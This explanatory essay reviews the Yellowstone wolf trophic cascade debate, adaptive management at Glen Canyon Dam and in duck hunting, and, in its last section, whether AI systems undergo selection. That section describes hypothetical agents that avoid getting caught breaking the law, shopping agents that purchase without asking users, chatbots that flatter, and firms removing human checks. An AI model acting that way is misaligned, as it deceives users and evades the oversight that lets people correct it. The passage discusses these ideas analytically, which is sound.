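Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, used willow heights that another team had recorded at 25 unfenced streamside sites in the northern range between 2001 and 2020. Average height rose from 92 cm to 192 cm. They then estimated each willow's crown volume, the space that its stems, branches and leaves take up, because volume reflects the amount of plant material better than height does. The formula came from measurements of other willows:

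ln(V) = 3.2511 × ln(h) − 1.1763

Here V is volume in cubic metres and h is height in metres. A willow 1 metre tall has a volume of about 0.3 cubic metres and one 2 metres tall about 2.9, so doubling the height multiplies the volume by more than nine. Average volume across the sites rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, an increase of about 1,500%. Ripple and colleagues compared this with 114 results from studies of trophic cascades around the world and found it exceeded 82% of them. A later correction raised that share to about 98%.

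They consider the estimate conservative because the measurements began six years after the first wolves arrived, when some willows had already started to grow.

### Objections to the willow figures

MacNulty and colleagues, including David Cooper, who had helped collect the original heights, reject this estimate in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025). They call the volume formula circular because the volumes used to derive it were calculated by multiplying each plant's height by two widths. This is partly right, since the conversion used only the heights of the willows at the 25 sites and so added no new information about them. But the formula contains information about how willows widen as they grow taller. If width had been unrelated to height, doubling the height would only have doubled the volume.

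Their objection about shape is stronger. The formula assumes a dome-shaped crown, and its developers warned that it would probably not suit moderately or heavily browsed willows. At the 25 sites, animals usually ate more than a quarter of the shoots each year. A tall willow with a ragged, lopsided crown takes up less space than the formula predicts.

The set of sites also changed during the study. Researchers measured 22 sites in 2020, but only three of those had measurements from 2001. If willows at the other 19 had already averaged 1 cubic metre in 2001, the true increase would have been about fivefold, not sixteenfold. Nobody knows their actual volume that year. Somewhat reassuringly, the original team reported to the National Science Foundation that willow heights were similar at the added and original sites about halfway through the period, according to a copy of the report in the grants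 database Grantome.

MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues also object to the global comparison because it assumes that plant communities have stabilized after a change, while Yellowstone's willows are still changing. In the news article *Did reintroducing Wolves to Yellowstone really cause an ecological cascade?*, Ripple responded that the critics had misunderstood the study, that its basic logic was sound and that a detailed reply was in preparation. The willows did grow, but the 1,500% figure is unreliable.

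Ripple and colleagues describe one creek where a fence had kept out large animals. In 2020, willows inside the fence averaged 195 cm tall, 18% taller than those outside. They interpret this small difference as a sign that browsing outside had fallen greatly. However, a water shortage that slowed growth both inside and outside the fence would produce the same result.

### Fences and artificial dams

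In 2001, Tom Hobbs, Cooper and colleagues at Colorado State University began an experiment that could separate the effects of browsing from those of water. They chose four areas along small streams, fenced eight plots to keep browsing animals out, and built imitation beaver dams from logs and pond liner (DeLoss, 2024, *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*). Some plots had a fence, some had a dam, some had both and some had neither. In 2009 the team added 21 untreated plots elsewhere to check that the original plots were typical.

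A fence removes nearly all browsing by large animals, which is more than wolves could remove. If willows inside a fence still fail to recover, reducing browsing is not enough by itself to restore them.

The willows initially averaged about 100 cm in height. After ten years, those with neither fence nor dam had reached about 127 cm, those with only a fence were slightly taller, and those with both had reached almost 250 cm. A conference abstract, *Understanding controls on state-transition of riparian willow ecosystems on Yellowstone's northern range*, gives results after 17 years. Untreated willows had grown by 60 cm and those with both treatments by more than 500 cm, with those given just one treatment in between.

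Untreated willows grew about 25 cm in the first ten years and about 35 cm in the next seven. Their growth had sped up, so the Colorado team's report on the first decade now looks too strong in concluding that there was no reason to believe wolves had restored the willows. Ripple and colleagues are right that early surveys can miss a slow recovery. But after 20 years the team still found only modest growth in the untreated plots, and Cooper said in The Wildlife Society's *Apex predators don't restore wetland willows* that elk and bison were still browsing the willows there extensively.

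Small fenced plots cannot test every effect wolves might have. For example, if browsing fell across a whole valley, beavers might eventually return and build the missing dams themselves. They have not yet returned to these streams in significant numbers, according to *Hot off the press*, a web post about the 20-year study.

### Why the damage persisted

An ecosystem has alternative stable states if it can settle into more than one lasting condition under the same outside pressures. *Hydrologic regime and herbivory stabilize an alternative state in Yellowstone National Park* (Wolf, Cooper and Hobbs, 2007) applied this idea to the northern range. In the old state, beaver dams kept the ground wet and willows supported the beavers. In the new one, willows are too short to support beavers, and without beavers the ground is too dry for willows to grow tall quickly.

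Suppose willows on wet ground can survive losing up to 60% of their shoots each year, but willows on dry ground recover only if they lose less than 20%. Browsing rises from 40% to 70%, the willows shrink, the beavers leave and the ground dries out. If predators then bring browsing back to 40%, the willows stay short, although 40% did them little harm before. Ecologists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis.

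Restoring the predators was not enough to repair the damage caused by removing them. Ripple and colleagues also accept this, and describe the eroded streams and lowered water tables as an example of hysteresis. They say they measured the strength of the cascade, not how far the ecosystem had recovered. The two groups therefore disagree less about the streams than their papers' titles suggest.

It is harder to show that the new state is stable and not just slow to change. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues describe the willows' recovery as ongoing, and Hobbs does not rule out that predators will restore the ecosystem over the next 40 years. Some streams may be recovering while others, whose channels have cut too deep, remain in the new state.

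The experiment also tested direct repair with dams and fences. Together, they produced a recovery in two decades that predators had not, but only on small plots, and people had to build and maintain them. *Rapid riparian ecosystem decline in Rocky Mountain National Park* describes a similar loss of willows and beavers in Colorado and recommends raising the water table and fencing out browsing animals in the most critical areas.

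### Stronger evidence from aspens

Aspens did not depend on beaver dams in the same way. In 1998 the only young aspens growing tall inside the park were in places that elk could not easily reach, such as rocky slopes, log piles and fenced plots, and their height was unrelated to soil moisture. Later growth began despite a drought from 2007 to 2011. This is convincing evidence that the aspens recovered because they were browsed less, but not of why browsing declined.

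Painter and colleagues surveyed 87 randomly chosen aspen stands in 2020 and 2021 and found new small trees in 43% of them, the first documented in the northern range since the 1940s. Plots where surveyors had found no aspens over 2 metres tall in 1997–98 now averaged 1,460 per hectare. Painter and colleagues reported this as a 152-fold increase.

The original researchers had added half a sapling to each plot's starting count because an increase from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. In *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2026) found an error in the conversion of this half-sapling to a density. Each plot covered 0.006 hectares, so half a sapling per plot is about 83 per hectare, not 9.6. Correcting the error makes the increase 17.5-fold, but this figure still depends on the arbitrary choice of half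 a sapling. Adding a tenth of a sapling instead would make it about 88-fold. The change from none to 1,460 saplings per hectare is more informative than any multiple.

The recovery was also uneven, which the average does not show. A fifth of the plots held 79% of the tall young aspens, and more than half held none. A stand counted towards the 43% if it had at least one new tree, and only 25% of stands had five or more. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues add that elk often browse aspens at 2 metres, the height that Painter and colleagues treated as a sign that a tree had escaped browsing.

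Oregon State University lists a 2026 correction to the aspen paper and a reply to the critics. In the reply, Painter, Beschta and Ripple maintain that the cascade is ecologically significant. The critics accept that a cascade occurred but dispute its strength. Both sides can be right about the aspens, since new trees in a minority of places may keep the species in the park even if most stands have barely changed.

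### What reduced the browsing

Wolves probably did not start the elk decline. In the winter of 1996–97 thousands of elk starved, and hunters shot many others that had left the park in search of food. The herd had recovered from earlier die-offs, but this time it kept shrinking. Wolf numbers in the northern range rose to nearly 100 by 2003, and wolves were soon killing more elk than hunters were. Managers sharply reduced the main late-winter hunt by 2005 and later ended it.

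Other predators had also been increasing. Cougars, which also eat mainly elk, began to recover in the 1980s without people releasing any. In one study, bears killed more elk calves than wolves or cougars did. Painter and colleagues credit the combination of predators with keeping the elk herd small this century. Wolves may have been essential to that combination, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

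Recent elk counts are similar to the lows that culling achieved in the 1960s, but 70 to 80% of the herd now winters outside the park, which may explain why aspens are recovering now and did not then. Elk may have moved to avoid predators, but they also gained better access to land outside the park. Direct killing did work outside the park, where hunting kept elk numbers lower and aspens continued to produce new trees during the decades when stands inside failed to.

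Bison multiplied as elk declined and have outnumbered them in the northern range since 2012. Wolves rarely kill bison because the adults are large and dangerous. In May 2018, Jansson and colleagues collected 173 bitten willow twigs from six sites and tested the saliva on them for DNA. They could identify the animal in 94 cases. Bison had taken 54% of those bites, deer 18% and elk 6%. The samples cover one winter and spring, and almost half gave no result, but the gap between bison and elk is wide. Even if predators had stopped elk from browsing entirely, the willows could still have been heavily browsed.

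Climate played a smaller part in the original decline of willows, since those outside the park had the same weather but did not collapse where hunting kept elk scarce. Climate matters more for recent growth. When the Colorado team compared willow growth rings with yearly records, the length of the growing season explained growth better than the number of elk or wolves did.

### Crediting wolves without a control site

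Researchers usually measure the effect of a change like this by recording conditions before and after it, both where it happened and in a similar place where it did not. If willows grew 100 cm in a valley with wolves and 60 cm in a matching valley without them, the estimated effect would be 40 cm. Yellowstone has no matching valley without wolves. Ripple and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison would have given stronger evidence, but point out that it is rarely possible with predators that range over a whole park. Aspens changed in similar ways after wolves returned to Banff and Jasper National Parks in Canada, which makes coincidence less likely, but researchers did not choose at random which parks got wolves.

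The fence experiment had controls for browsing and water but not for wolves, because every plot was in a park with wolves. It can show the effects of less browsing, but not how much of the reduction in browsing was due to wolves.

Even with perfect data, it might not be possible to assign wolves a fixed share of the credit. Suppose a fence alone adds 100 cm to a willow's growth, a dam alone adds 150 cm, and the two together add 440 cm. The fence then adds 100 cm without the dam and 290 cm with it. Wolves and hunters pose a similar problem because managers cut back hunting as predators took more elk. Without wolves, the hunt might have continued and had some of the same effect.

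An agency that wants to know whether releasing predators worked therefore has to plan the comparison beforehand, as in a management experiment. Colorado released its first five wolves in December 2023. Cooper expects them to affect vegetation even less than Yellowstone's did, because hunting already limits the state's elk. Testing that forecast will require measurements from valleys that wolves have not yet reached.

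## Adaptive management on the Colorado River and in duck hunting

The Yellowstone dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody planned a comparison before the wolves arrived. Adaptive management is meant to make such planning routine in running a river, a fishery or a hunting season. Managers predict what a policy will do, monitor what happens and use what they learn to revise the policy.

An agency can combine adaptive management with either indirect steering or direct intervention. At Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, managers change the flow and temperature of the Colorado River so that conditions favour some species and landforms. In duck hunting, the US government limits the killing directly and uses each year's bird counts to improve the limits.

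### Learning on purpose

Adaptive management comes from Holling, who later wrote the critique of command and control with Meffe. In 1978 he edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Environmental assessments at the time usually predicted a project's effects once, before construction, and seldom checked the prediction afterwards. Holling and his co-workers expected ecosystems to keep surprising managers, so they wanted policies that would reveal mistakes while they were still small enough to recover from. They ran short workshops in which scientists and officials built a simulation model together, partly to find out what they didn't know.

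Carl Walters, a Canadian fisheries scientist, turned this into a formal decision problem in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). A passive adaptive manager acts on the best current estimate and updates it as results come in. An active manager sometimes chooses a policy that looks slightly worse today because its results would settle an important question.

Suppose a salmon agency has let about a million fish spawn every year for decades. One model predicts that letting two million spawn would raise the yearly catch by a million fish, and another predicts that it would lower the catch by half a million. The agency gives the first model a 30% chance of being right. The change would therefore lower the expected yearly catch by 50,000 fish, so a passive manager keeps the old policy. Because the number of spawners never changes, the agency can never learn from its catch records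 whether that was a mistake.

Suppose a four-year trial would show whether the first model is right, but would lose the agency two million fish. If the model is right, the agency gains a million fish a year afterwards, or 20 million over 20 years. At a 30% chance, the expected gain is six million fish, three times the loss from the trial.

The calculation assumes that four years would be enough. Ocean conditions also affect salmon, so a real agency would want to raise the number of spawners in some rivers and not in others, and to wait through both good and bad years. Trial and error includes neither precaution. A manager who cuts a quota after a poor season and then sees catches rise may credit the cut, although a warm spring could also have caused the increase. An active experiment needs rival predictions made in advance, a change large enough to tell them apart, and someone with the authority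 to act on the result.

### Floods to rebuild sandbars

Before Glen Canyon Dam, spring floods carried sand through the Grand Canyon and left it in bars along the banks. Boaters camp on these bars, and the slack water behind them can shelter young native fish. Wind also blows sand from the bars over archaeological sites, which protects the sites from erosion. Since 1963 the dam has trapped most of the sand. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026) puts the supply at less than 5% of its pre-dam level. Most of the sand that still reaches the upper canyon comes from the Paria River, a tributary that joins the Colorado about 16 miles below the dam.

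Managers have responded with short artificial floods. The high water lifts sand off the riverbed and drops it along the banks, above the level that ordinary flows reach. Grand Canyon Trust's *How Grand Canyon High-flow Experiments Work* explains that operators make up for each flood with lower flows in the following months, so the dam does not release more water over the year.

The main lesson of the first flood, in 1996, was that scientists had overestimated the sand supply. Managers had not timed the flood to follow a delivery of sand from a tributary, so it built bars partly with sand from elsewhere in the channel. At two bars in a stretch where the sand on the riverbed was coarse, only 10% of the sand above a moderate water level was left afterwards. Scientists then reviewed the sediment records and found that tributary sand did not build up from year to year when dam releases were moderate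 or high. Managers would therefore have to release floods soon after the Paria delivered sand, rather than save the sand for an occasional large flood.

A flood in 2004 tested that idea, and bars grew in the upstream half of Marble Canyon, the stretch that begins at the Paria. But restoring every bar at once would have taken more sand than is usually available. The next prediction was that frequent floods, each after a new delivery of sand, would build up the bars over time.

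In 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, adopted a protocol to test this. The bureau considers a flood in spring or autumn when enough sand has accumulated. The 2016 flood peaked at 36,000 cubic feet (about 1,000 cubic metres) a second, two to six times the normal flow, according to KJZZ's *Experimental High Flows Begin At Glen Canyon Dam* (2016).

| Period | Times enough sand had accumulated | Floods released | Usual result for the bars |
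|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5 | 4 | floods added more sand than ordinary flows removed |
| 2017–2025 | 5 | 2 | ordinary flows removed more sand than floods added |

How often floods occur affects whether a sandbar grows or shrinks. For example, if each flood adds 100 tonnes of sand and ordinary flows remove 40 tonnes a year, the bar gains 20 tonnes per cycle with a flood every two years but loses 60 tonnes per cycle with a flood every four.

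The flows between floods also differed from year to year, which confounds the comparison between the two periods. Records from individual bars are stronger evidence. Across the 12 bars that scientists have surveyed in Marble Canyon since 1990, the average volume of high sand has fallen only slightly, but half the bars have been shrinking for decades and almost half have been growing. When managers released three floods in three years, from 2012 to 2014, four of the six shrinking bars gained sand, and the gains were still there 11 months after each flood.

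The floods became rare for reasons that had little to do with sand. Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program's *A 2021 Fall HFE* records that managers cancelled one in 2021 because the reservoir was low, even though about 1.6 million tonnes of sand were available. The next year fish biologists warned that even a 24-hour flood could substantially increase the danger to native fish. In 2025 operating constraints and a federal government shutdown prevented another flood, according to Bureau of Reclamation (2025) meeting notes. Two floods in nine years are too few to show whether frequent floods work, and Topping and colleagues conclude that the missing floods have held back both learning and sandbar growth.

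Even when a flood goes ahead, its effects can be hard to interpret. High Country News reported that researchers counted 63% fewer young humpback chub, a protected native fish, after one of the earlier floods than before it. But the Little Colorado River, where most of the chub live, had flooded naturally at the same time. The natural flood may have washed fish downstream, and the murky water it left may have interfered with the count.

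### Steady weekends for insects

The dam also affects the river's insects, which feed its fish, birds and bats. Operators release more water when demand for electricity is high and less when it is low, so the river below rises and falls every day. Many insects lay their eggs at the water's edge. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Bug Flows* explains that eggs laid along the high-water mark dry out and die, typically within hours, once the water drops.

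From May to August in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, dam operators held the river low and steady at weekends and let it fluctuate as usual on weekdays, so that insect eggs laid at the weekend waterline would stay under water all week. The schedule changed how many eggs survived without anyone stocking insects or feeding fish, and it let the dam produce power normally on weekdays, when power was worth most.

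Light traps caught an average of 91 caddisflies an hour in 2017 and 358 in 2018, the first year of the experiment, according to iNFOnews' *Changing water flow leads to more bugs in Grand Canyon*. There were 34% more adult midges on weekends than on weekdays. Boat anglers reported catching about 18% more fish, but a biologist with the state's fish agency told The Colorado Sun (2019) that they caught more because lures work better in low, steady water, so the catch is poor evidence that there were more fish.

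The midge result was also misleading. Comparing weekends with weekdays in the same summer measures when adult midges fly, and they could fly more in steady water without the population growing. After three years, a Bureau of Reclamation summary reported more caddisflies throughout the river and more algae but, contrary to the prediction, no increase in midges. Managers learned this only because they had made a specific prediction and kept counting after a promising first summer.

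### Cooling the river to stop bass

Smallmouth bass are predatory sport fish that people introduced to the upper Colorado basin, where they have devastated native fish. For decades, cold water protected the Grand Canyon from the bass. When Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, was full, the turbine intakes drew deep, cold water. Individual bass sometimes came through the dam, but the river below was too cold for them to breed.

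Drought has lowered the reservoir's warm surface water, where bass live, towards the dam's intakes. In 2022 the water leaving the dam reached a record 21 °C, and in July crews caught a young bass in a backwater below the dam. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the bass that enter the turbines survive. The largest protected population of humpback chub lives farther downstream.

The dam has bypass tubes about 100 feet (30 metres) below the turbine intakes. Water from them is cold but generates no electricity. In 2024 Reclamation mixed it with the warm water from the turbines to keep the river below 15.5 °C as far as the mouth of the Little Colorado, 77 miles below the dam. Bass begin to spawn once the water has stayed at about 16 °C for several days.

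*LTEMP SEIS Cool Mix Flow Summary Report* (Mihalevich and Hines, 2025) describes how managers adjusted the mixture every week. On Monday, Reclamation sent the latest water temperatures to the Western Area Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dam's electricity. The power agency proposed several hourly schedules, and Reclamation tested them in models of the river's temperature. The two agencies chose a schedule together on Wednesday, and it took effect on Saturday. They released most of the cold water at night and around midday, which kept the turbines running in the evening, when electricity is most valuable.

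The releases ran from 9 July to 18 November, and 32.5% of the water bypassed the turbines. The river at the Little Colorado was warmer than 15.5 °C on 29 days that year, compared with about 135 days in a model of the same year without the releases. In one place Mihalevich and Hines compare the 135 days with only the 14 warm days after the releases began, which somewhat overstates the cooling.

Crews looked for signs of breeding using nets, electric currents, divers, sonar and tests for DNA in the water, and found no young bass that had hatched in 2024. Older bass grew only 8 or 9 mm over the year, compared with about 25 mm the year before, so fewer of them would soon be large enough to spawn. The overall catch also fell, but this is weaker evidence because bass may be harder to catch in cold water and crews were also removing them.

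Scientists had no second river like the Colorado below the dam to leave uncooled for comparison, so they used models to forecast the same year with and without the releases. *Causal Inference, Adaptive Management and Environmental Flows* (2026) describes this method. *Response of Smallmouth Bass and Other Species to Cool Mix* (Yackulic and Deemer, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate that the bass population would have doubled without the releases. That estimate depends on the model, but the absence of young bass in 2024, after bass had bred in both previous years, is good evidence that cooling worked.

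The cold water also had side effects. Young chub grew nearly 8 mm a month, which is normal for the canyon, but they would have grown about 4 mm a month more in warmer water. A 300 g rainbow trout gained about 1% in weight over the period and would have lost about 6% without the cold water. Trout are not native to the river either, but anglers value them.

Buying electricity to replace what the bypassed water would have generated cost $18.97 million. The money came from a fund that also pays for maintaining the dam and its power lines, and the power agency cut its capital spending by $6.8 million as a result. Reclamation repeated the releases in 2025 for a shorter period. According to Bureau of Reclamation (2026) meeting notes, which carry a warning that they were written by AI and may contain errors, this cost $6.5 million. Crews again confirmed no young bass, and their total bass catch was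 about 82% lower than in 2024.

### Removing fish directly

The programme has also tested catching unwanted fish directly. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed 23,266 non-native fish, 82% of them rainbow trout, from a 9.4-mile stretch of river near the Little Colorado. Trout eat young chub and compete with them for food. *An experiment to control nonnative fish in the Colorado River, Grand Canyon* (Coggins and Yard, 2011) reports that trout numbers in the stretch fell by as much as 90% and that native fish apparently increased.

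An agency that looked only at those two results would have declared success too early, because trout had also declined in a comparison stretch 20 miles upstream, where nobody was removing them. Drought had also warmed the river, which helps young native fish. In *Nonnative fish control in the Colorado River in Grand Canyon, Arizona*, Coggins, Yard and Pine (2011) therefore could not tell whether the removals had caused the increase in native fish, though removal may still work.

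Removal also has to continue for as long as new fish arrive. On the upper Colorado, agencies spend millions of dollars a year controlling bass, and the bass still eat chub there. Cooling the river affects every bass at once, including those crews cannot find, and prevents breeding. But it doesn't stop more bass from coming through the dam.

Changing the habitat permanently is a third option. In 2025 contractors cut a channel through the backwater where bass had bred, so the river now flows through it. According to Bureau of Reclamation (2025) minutes, the water there is already cooler. The work uses no electricity, but bass may spawn elsewhere if the whole river is warm.

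### The decision to stop in 2026

In February 2026 Wayne Pullan, Reclamation's regional director, told a committee of the programme that the agency could not skip a year of cooling the river and hope for the best. On 6 August, when the river was already warm enough for bass to breed, he announced that the agency would not cool it that year. The Arizona Daily Star reports that he cited concerns about hydropower and promised more bass removal instead.

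Mountain snowpack had hit a record low the previous winter, and Lake Powell held less than a quarter of its capacity. At the end of September, its surface was 28 feet (8.5 metres) above the lowest level at which the dam can generate power, according to *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026). The power agency had estimated that a third year of cooling could cost up to $40 million.

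A low reservoir makes cooling the river both more necessary and more expensive. Warmer water and more bass pass through the turbines, and the dam has less electricity to give up. When the reservoir is full, the river stays cold without anyone paying for bypass water.

The utilities that buy the dam's power argued that they should not have to pay the whole cost of protecting native fish. Their association asked what other remedy would consistently cost more than $20 million to $30 million a year. Removing bass upstream may well cost less each year, but it has not protected the chub as well as cold water did below the dam. Conservation groups and anglers warned that the river could reach about 25 °C, which would endanger the trout.

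The chub entered that summer in good condition. Their numbers had increased enough for the government to reclassify them from endangered to threatened in 2021, and warm water had recently helped them grow and breed. That warmth is now a danger to them because it also suits bass. Surveys of young bass after the uncooled summer will test the models' forecasts, although the record-low reservoir makes 2026 an imperfect comparison with 2024.

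The decision was part of a wider pattern. *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* (Walton, 2026) reports that the administration decided against environmental releases that year even though conditions had met the scientific thresholds for them. In August the federal government issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028, which are meant to keep the reservoir above 3,510 feet, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. On 2 December an environmental group sued two federal agencies. *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon's Imperiled Fish* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) argues that the new plans for operating the river lack conservation measures that the Endangered Species Act requires.

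Cold water works only while someone keeps paying for it, whereas a virus, once released, keeps working without further funding. The cold-water experiment was safe to try because it could be reversed, but that also made it easy to abandon.

### Rival models of the duck population

Each year the U.S. government decides how long the duck hunting season will last and how many ducks a hunter may take per day. Since 1995 it has set these limits with a method that lets it learn from each year's results. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service supports the decision with an annual report, such as *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season*.

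Biologists had disagreed for decades about how hunting affects duck populations. If hunting deaths are additive, each duck shot means one fewer duck in spring. If they are compensatory, moderate hunting has little effect on the number of ducks in spring, because the remaining ducks have more food and space and fewer of them die of other causes. Biologists also disagreed about how much crowding reduces the number of young per pair (density dependence). If this effect is strong, a smaller population replaces its losses quickly.

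Combining the two possible effects of hunting with weak or strong density dependence gives four models of the mallard population in the middle of the continent. In 1995 the Service gave each model a weight of 0.25, where a weight is the probability that the model is the best description of the four. Each year, the models predict the next spring's mallard population, crews count the birds from aircraft, and the models that predicted more accurately gain weight.

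The rule for updating a weight is

new weight = (old weight × L) / (sum of old weight × L over all the models)

where L, the likelihood, measures how probable the observed count would be if the model were right.

Suppose there are only two models, each with a weight of 0.5. The additive model predicts 7.2 million mallards and the compensatory model predicts 8 million. Both predictions typically miss by about 0.4 million. The survey finds 7.4 million, which is half a typical error from the additive prediction and one and a half from the compensatory one. On a normal curve, the relative likelihoods are about 0.88 and 0.32. The additive model's weight rises to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.16), or about 0.73, and the compensatory model's falls to 0.27.

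One accurate prediction is not enough to show which model is right, because drought or a survey error could have produced the same count. A count nearer 8 million the next year would move the weights back.

### From weights to hunting rules

The government chooses a restrictive, moderate or liberal package of rules, or closes the season. It aims for the largest total harvest over the long run, but gives less credit for ducks taken when the population is likely to fall below an agreed goal. A computer works out which package does best on average across the models, using their current weights, for every combination of mallard numbers and ponds on the Canadian prairies, where many of the ducks breed. Officials then look up the package for the year's counts in the resulting table.

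Continuing the example, suppose the two packages would yield these average harvests, in millions of ducks a year:

| Package | If hunting deaths are additive | If they are compensatory | Average with equal weights | Average after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

When the models have equal weights, the liberal package is slightly better. After one survey, the moderate package is clearly better, although the government has not changed its aim and still does not know which model is right. Hunters, biologists and officials can therefore keep disagreeing about the biology while accepting the same procedure for setting the season.

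### Three decades of liberal seasons

The programme has run every year since 1995, which few other attempts at adaptive management can match. By the 2010s, models with weakly density-dependent reproduction had much more weight than the alternatives, but models with additive hunting deaths had only moderately more. The original argument over hunting has been harder to resolve than the one about reproduction.

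The seasons are a likely reason. An official at the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission notes that liberal 60-day seasons have been in place throughout, in years with many ducks and few. Managers can distinguish between two models that disagree about the effect of heavy hunting only if hunting pressure changes. When the models make nearly the same prediction, L is nearly the same for both, and the weights barely change. The method is passive in Walters's sense, because it picks the package with the best expected harvest without counting what managers could learn from a different season.

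Under active adaptive management, the government might have shortened the season in some years just to see what happened. Not doing so is defensible, because hunters would have lost opportunities and nothing in the models suggested that the ducks needed the protection. But it leaves the government with less evidence about the effects of hunting than thirty years of data would suggest. The much shorter seasons of the late 1980s and early 1990s provide some comparison.

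The question matters more now that mallards are scarce. The 2026 survey found 33.4 million breeding ducks of all kinds, close to the long-term average, but the mallard estimate was the lowest in 33 years, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) will use the results for the 2027–2028 season, so more than a year passes between a count and the hunting it influences.

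Ducks Unlimited, a wetland conservation group, expects the government to recommend liberal seasons again. It reports that the harvest is still sustainable according to the models, and that scientists attribute low duck numbers much more to drought and wetland loss than to hunting. That explanation is convincing, since ducks need ponds to breed and the number of ponds varies greatly from year to year. Still, a low count under an unchanged season cannot show how many more mallards would have survived under a shorter one.

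### How often anyone carries it out

Glen Canyon and the duck programme are unusual because managers made predictions, changed something and kept measuring for decades. *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997) reviews 25 planning exercises that Walters had taken part in. Only seven led to a large experiment, and he considered two of those well designed, with adequate comparison sites and repetition. Most of the others disappeared or went on refining their models indefinitely.

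Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters counted more than 100 attempts. Most never ran an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He named three main causes: agencies lacked money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few people would take on the hard work of leading such a programme. The 1997 review had also blamed researchers and managers who saw experiments as a threat to their existing work, and conflicts over values, for example when restoring a river would harm an endangered species that had done well under the old management.

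*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) reports a more systematic search of the scientific literature. Of 1,336 articles on the subject, 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. They described 54 separate projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data.

Walters relied heavily on his own experience, but he could include plans that failed before anyone published a result. A literature search misses those failures, as well as agencies that learn from their policies without publishing a paper or calling it adaptive management. Since these omissions bias the result in opposite directions, 13 out of 54 is best read as the share of projects that outsiders can check. Neither review measured how often adaptive management left an ecosystem in better condition than ordinary management would have.

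A more recent review, *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), finds that many obstacles lie outside the projects, in laws, institutions and the ecosystems being managed. Better experimental design would not remove these obstacles.

The duck programme avoided several of the usual problems. Aerial surveys had been running since 1955, so the programme did not need funding for new monitoring, and officials had to set a season every year anyway. Hunters never had to give up a liberal season for the sake of learning. At Glen Canyon the monitoring was good and the scientists had a clear plan, but each cold release or flood left utilities with less electricity to sell. Managers stopped the experiments in the years when the reservoir was lowest and the answers mattered most.

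## Whether AI systems undergo selection, and who controls it

AI systems do not breed as ducks, cod and rabbits do, so the ecological record applies to them only if some other process meets the three requirements for selection: a trait varies, it affects how many descendants a system leaves, and those descendants inherit it. None of these requires genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development meets all three. Critics of the essay mostly accept this but dispute what follows from it.

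### What AI systems inherit

A model's weights are the closest thing it has to a genome. They are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them or fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuned model is a descendant that resembles its parent except where the new training changed it. People also reuse the prompts, code, tools and memory files that surround a model. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before.

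Developers choose which versions of an AI system to release and build on, firms choose which to deploy, and users choose which to keep using. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so parts of the winning design spread into a rival product.

Hendrycks bases the general claim on the Price equation, which describes how a population's average changes without mentioning biology. A common form is

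Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a system's trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between a system and its descendants. The first term is selection, and the second is change between parent and descendant.

Suppose half of all shopping agents make 10% of their purchases without asking the user and the other half make 50%, so the average is 30%. Firms copy the second kind three times as often, and this selection raises the average to 40%. The developer then retrains every copy to halve its rate, which lowers the average to 20%, below where it started. Meeting the three requirements therefore shows that selection is acting on AI systems, but not that it determines what they become.

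### Selection and training

Within a training run, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one model's weights to improve its score. This optimises the model, but no system in the run leaves more descendants than another. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

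Training and selection can still combine. Training might make a chatbot flatter people, and the habit might then spread because users prefer chatbots that flatter them. Evidence that a bad trait arose in training is not evidence that selection produced it or will spread it.

Some methods do select among AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming problems. The results largely determine which agents produce further versions. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, so this is closer to breeding corn than to evolution in the wild.

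### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because lions that do so leave more offspring.

In the commercial version of Hendrycks's argument, one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Rivals copy it or lose business, and firms gradually remove human checks because the checks slow things down. Some developers may build considerate systems, but Hendrycks expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

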